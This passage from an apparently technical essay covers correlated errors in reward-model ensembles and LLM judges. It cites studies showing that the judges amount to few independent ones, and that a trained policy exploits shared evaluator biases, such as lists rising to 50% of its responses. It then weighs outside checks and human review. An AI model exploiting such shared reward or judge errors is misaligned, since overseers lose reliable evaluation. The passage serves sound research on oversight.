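The pretraining ensemble prevented none of these faults. The overuse of lists was slightly less widespread than the others, with the rise to 50% appearing in three of the five members and in the ensemble. The explanation in *Helping or Herding?* is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

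A tiny shared error can cause such a change. The experiment with lists used β = 0.05. If 8% of the reference policy's answers were also lists, and lists were otherwise no better or worse than other answers, a bonus of 0.12 points would raise their share to 50% under optimal training. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.12 points corresponds to people preferring the list 53% of the time. Such an error would hardly affect a reward model's test accuracy, and averaging can't remove it if every member has it.

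### Shared error across model families

One might expect reward models from different companies to differ more than five T5 models do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

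The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above 2.6. Hard items don't explain this, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on items where at least 80% of people agreed. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

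Kohli's test on RewardBench is closer to what a reward model does, since the judges had to choose the better of two responses. The error correlation was 0.44, and the effective size was 2.0. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, though a developer would need correct answers to identify that judge.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This probably overstates the annotators' independence, because it measures their errors against the majority view of the same group, so a mistake that most of them make counts as the right answer.

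*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice questions on a much larger scale. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the errors those answers cause are the ones that matter for an ensemble, because averaging won't remove them.

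On the first leaderboard, being from the same company was associated with an agreement rate about 7 points higher, and having the same architecture was associated with a rate about 8 points higher. Most of the agreement above chance remains when models share neither. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity, and finds that language models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

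Better models can make a more accurate ensemble even when their errors are more correlated, so higher correlation alone is no reason to prefer weaker models. Suppose better models reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.6 but raise the error correlation from 0.4 to 0.6. The effective size of an ensemble of five falls from 1.9 to 1.5, but the variance of its averaged error also falls, from 0.52 to 0.41.

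These studies mostly concern models that answer questions, and reward models trained on comparisons may err differently. Still, Afrin and Shihab's estimate of 1.5 for four reward models does not suggest that reward models do much better.

### Evaluators that err differently

By the variance formula, adding one evaluator with independent errors can reduce the variance more than adding any number of similar models. The averaged error of the five models with an error correlation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.6, and adding similar models can't bring this below 0.5. Adding one evaluator with independent errors of the same size brings it to 0.44 if all six have equal weight. Even if the independent evaluator's error variance is three times as large, the variance of the average falls to 0.5, the limit for adding similar models.

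Such an evaluator is hard to find. New pretraining seeds helped by a few points, and choosing judges from different families didn't help Kohli's panel. Better weighting can't replace independence either. The stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve, even when a method could use correct answers to set its weights. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on 98.4% of legal questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

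Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgement are more promising. An answer key or a set of software tests doesn't reward confidence or length. But such checks cover only part of what people ask for, and they don't help if the policy never passes them. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, the policy solved none of the programming problems, so the software tests couldn't distinguish between its answers.

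For open-ended prompts, developers may have to use another reward model as the outside check. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of −0.21 between their scores on such prompts, so at least one of them measured quality poorly. They also show that two outside measures can be used to correct for each other's random errors if those errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The correction worked in simulations. On real data, they had only 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, so the guaranteed limits on error were too wide to be informative. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

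A narrower check takes much less work. Developers can compare the trained policy's responses with the comparison data on simple features such as length, lists, copying and numbers. A hundred responses would be enough to notice that the share of responses with lists had risen from 8% to 50%. This check doesn't show whether the change is bad, and it covers only features that someone thought to measure, but it doesn't depend on any reward model.

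Human review can find faults that nobody thought to measure, if it includes responses that all the models score highly. If 5% of those responses have a serious fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reviewers still have to recognise the fault, which for a response like F means checking the facts. Its confidence may impress them, as it may have impressed the annotators whose choices trained the reward models.

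Developers with rival specifications already need a separate reward model for each, so they can also build each one from a different pretrained model and collect its comparisons from different annotators. This would make both candidates somewhat less likely to overrate the same response, though the evidence from T5 models and from Kohli's panel suggests that the gain would be modest.
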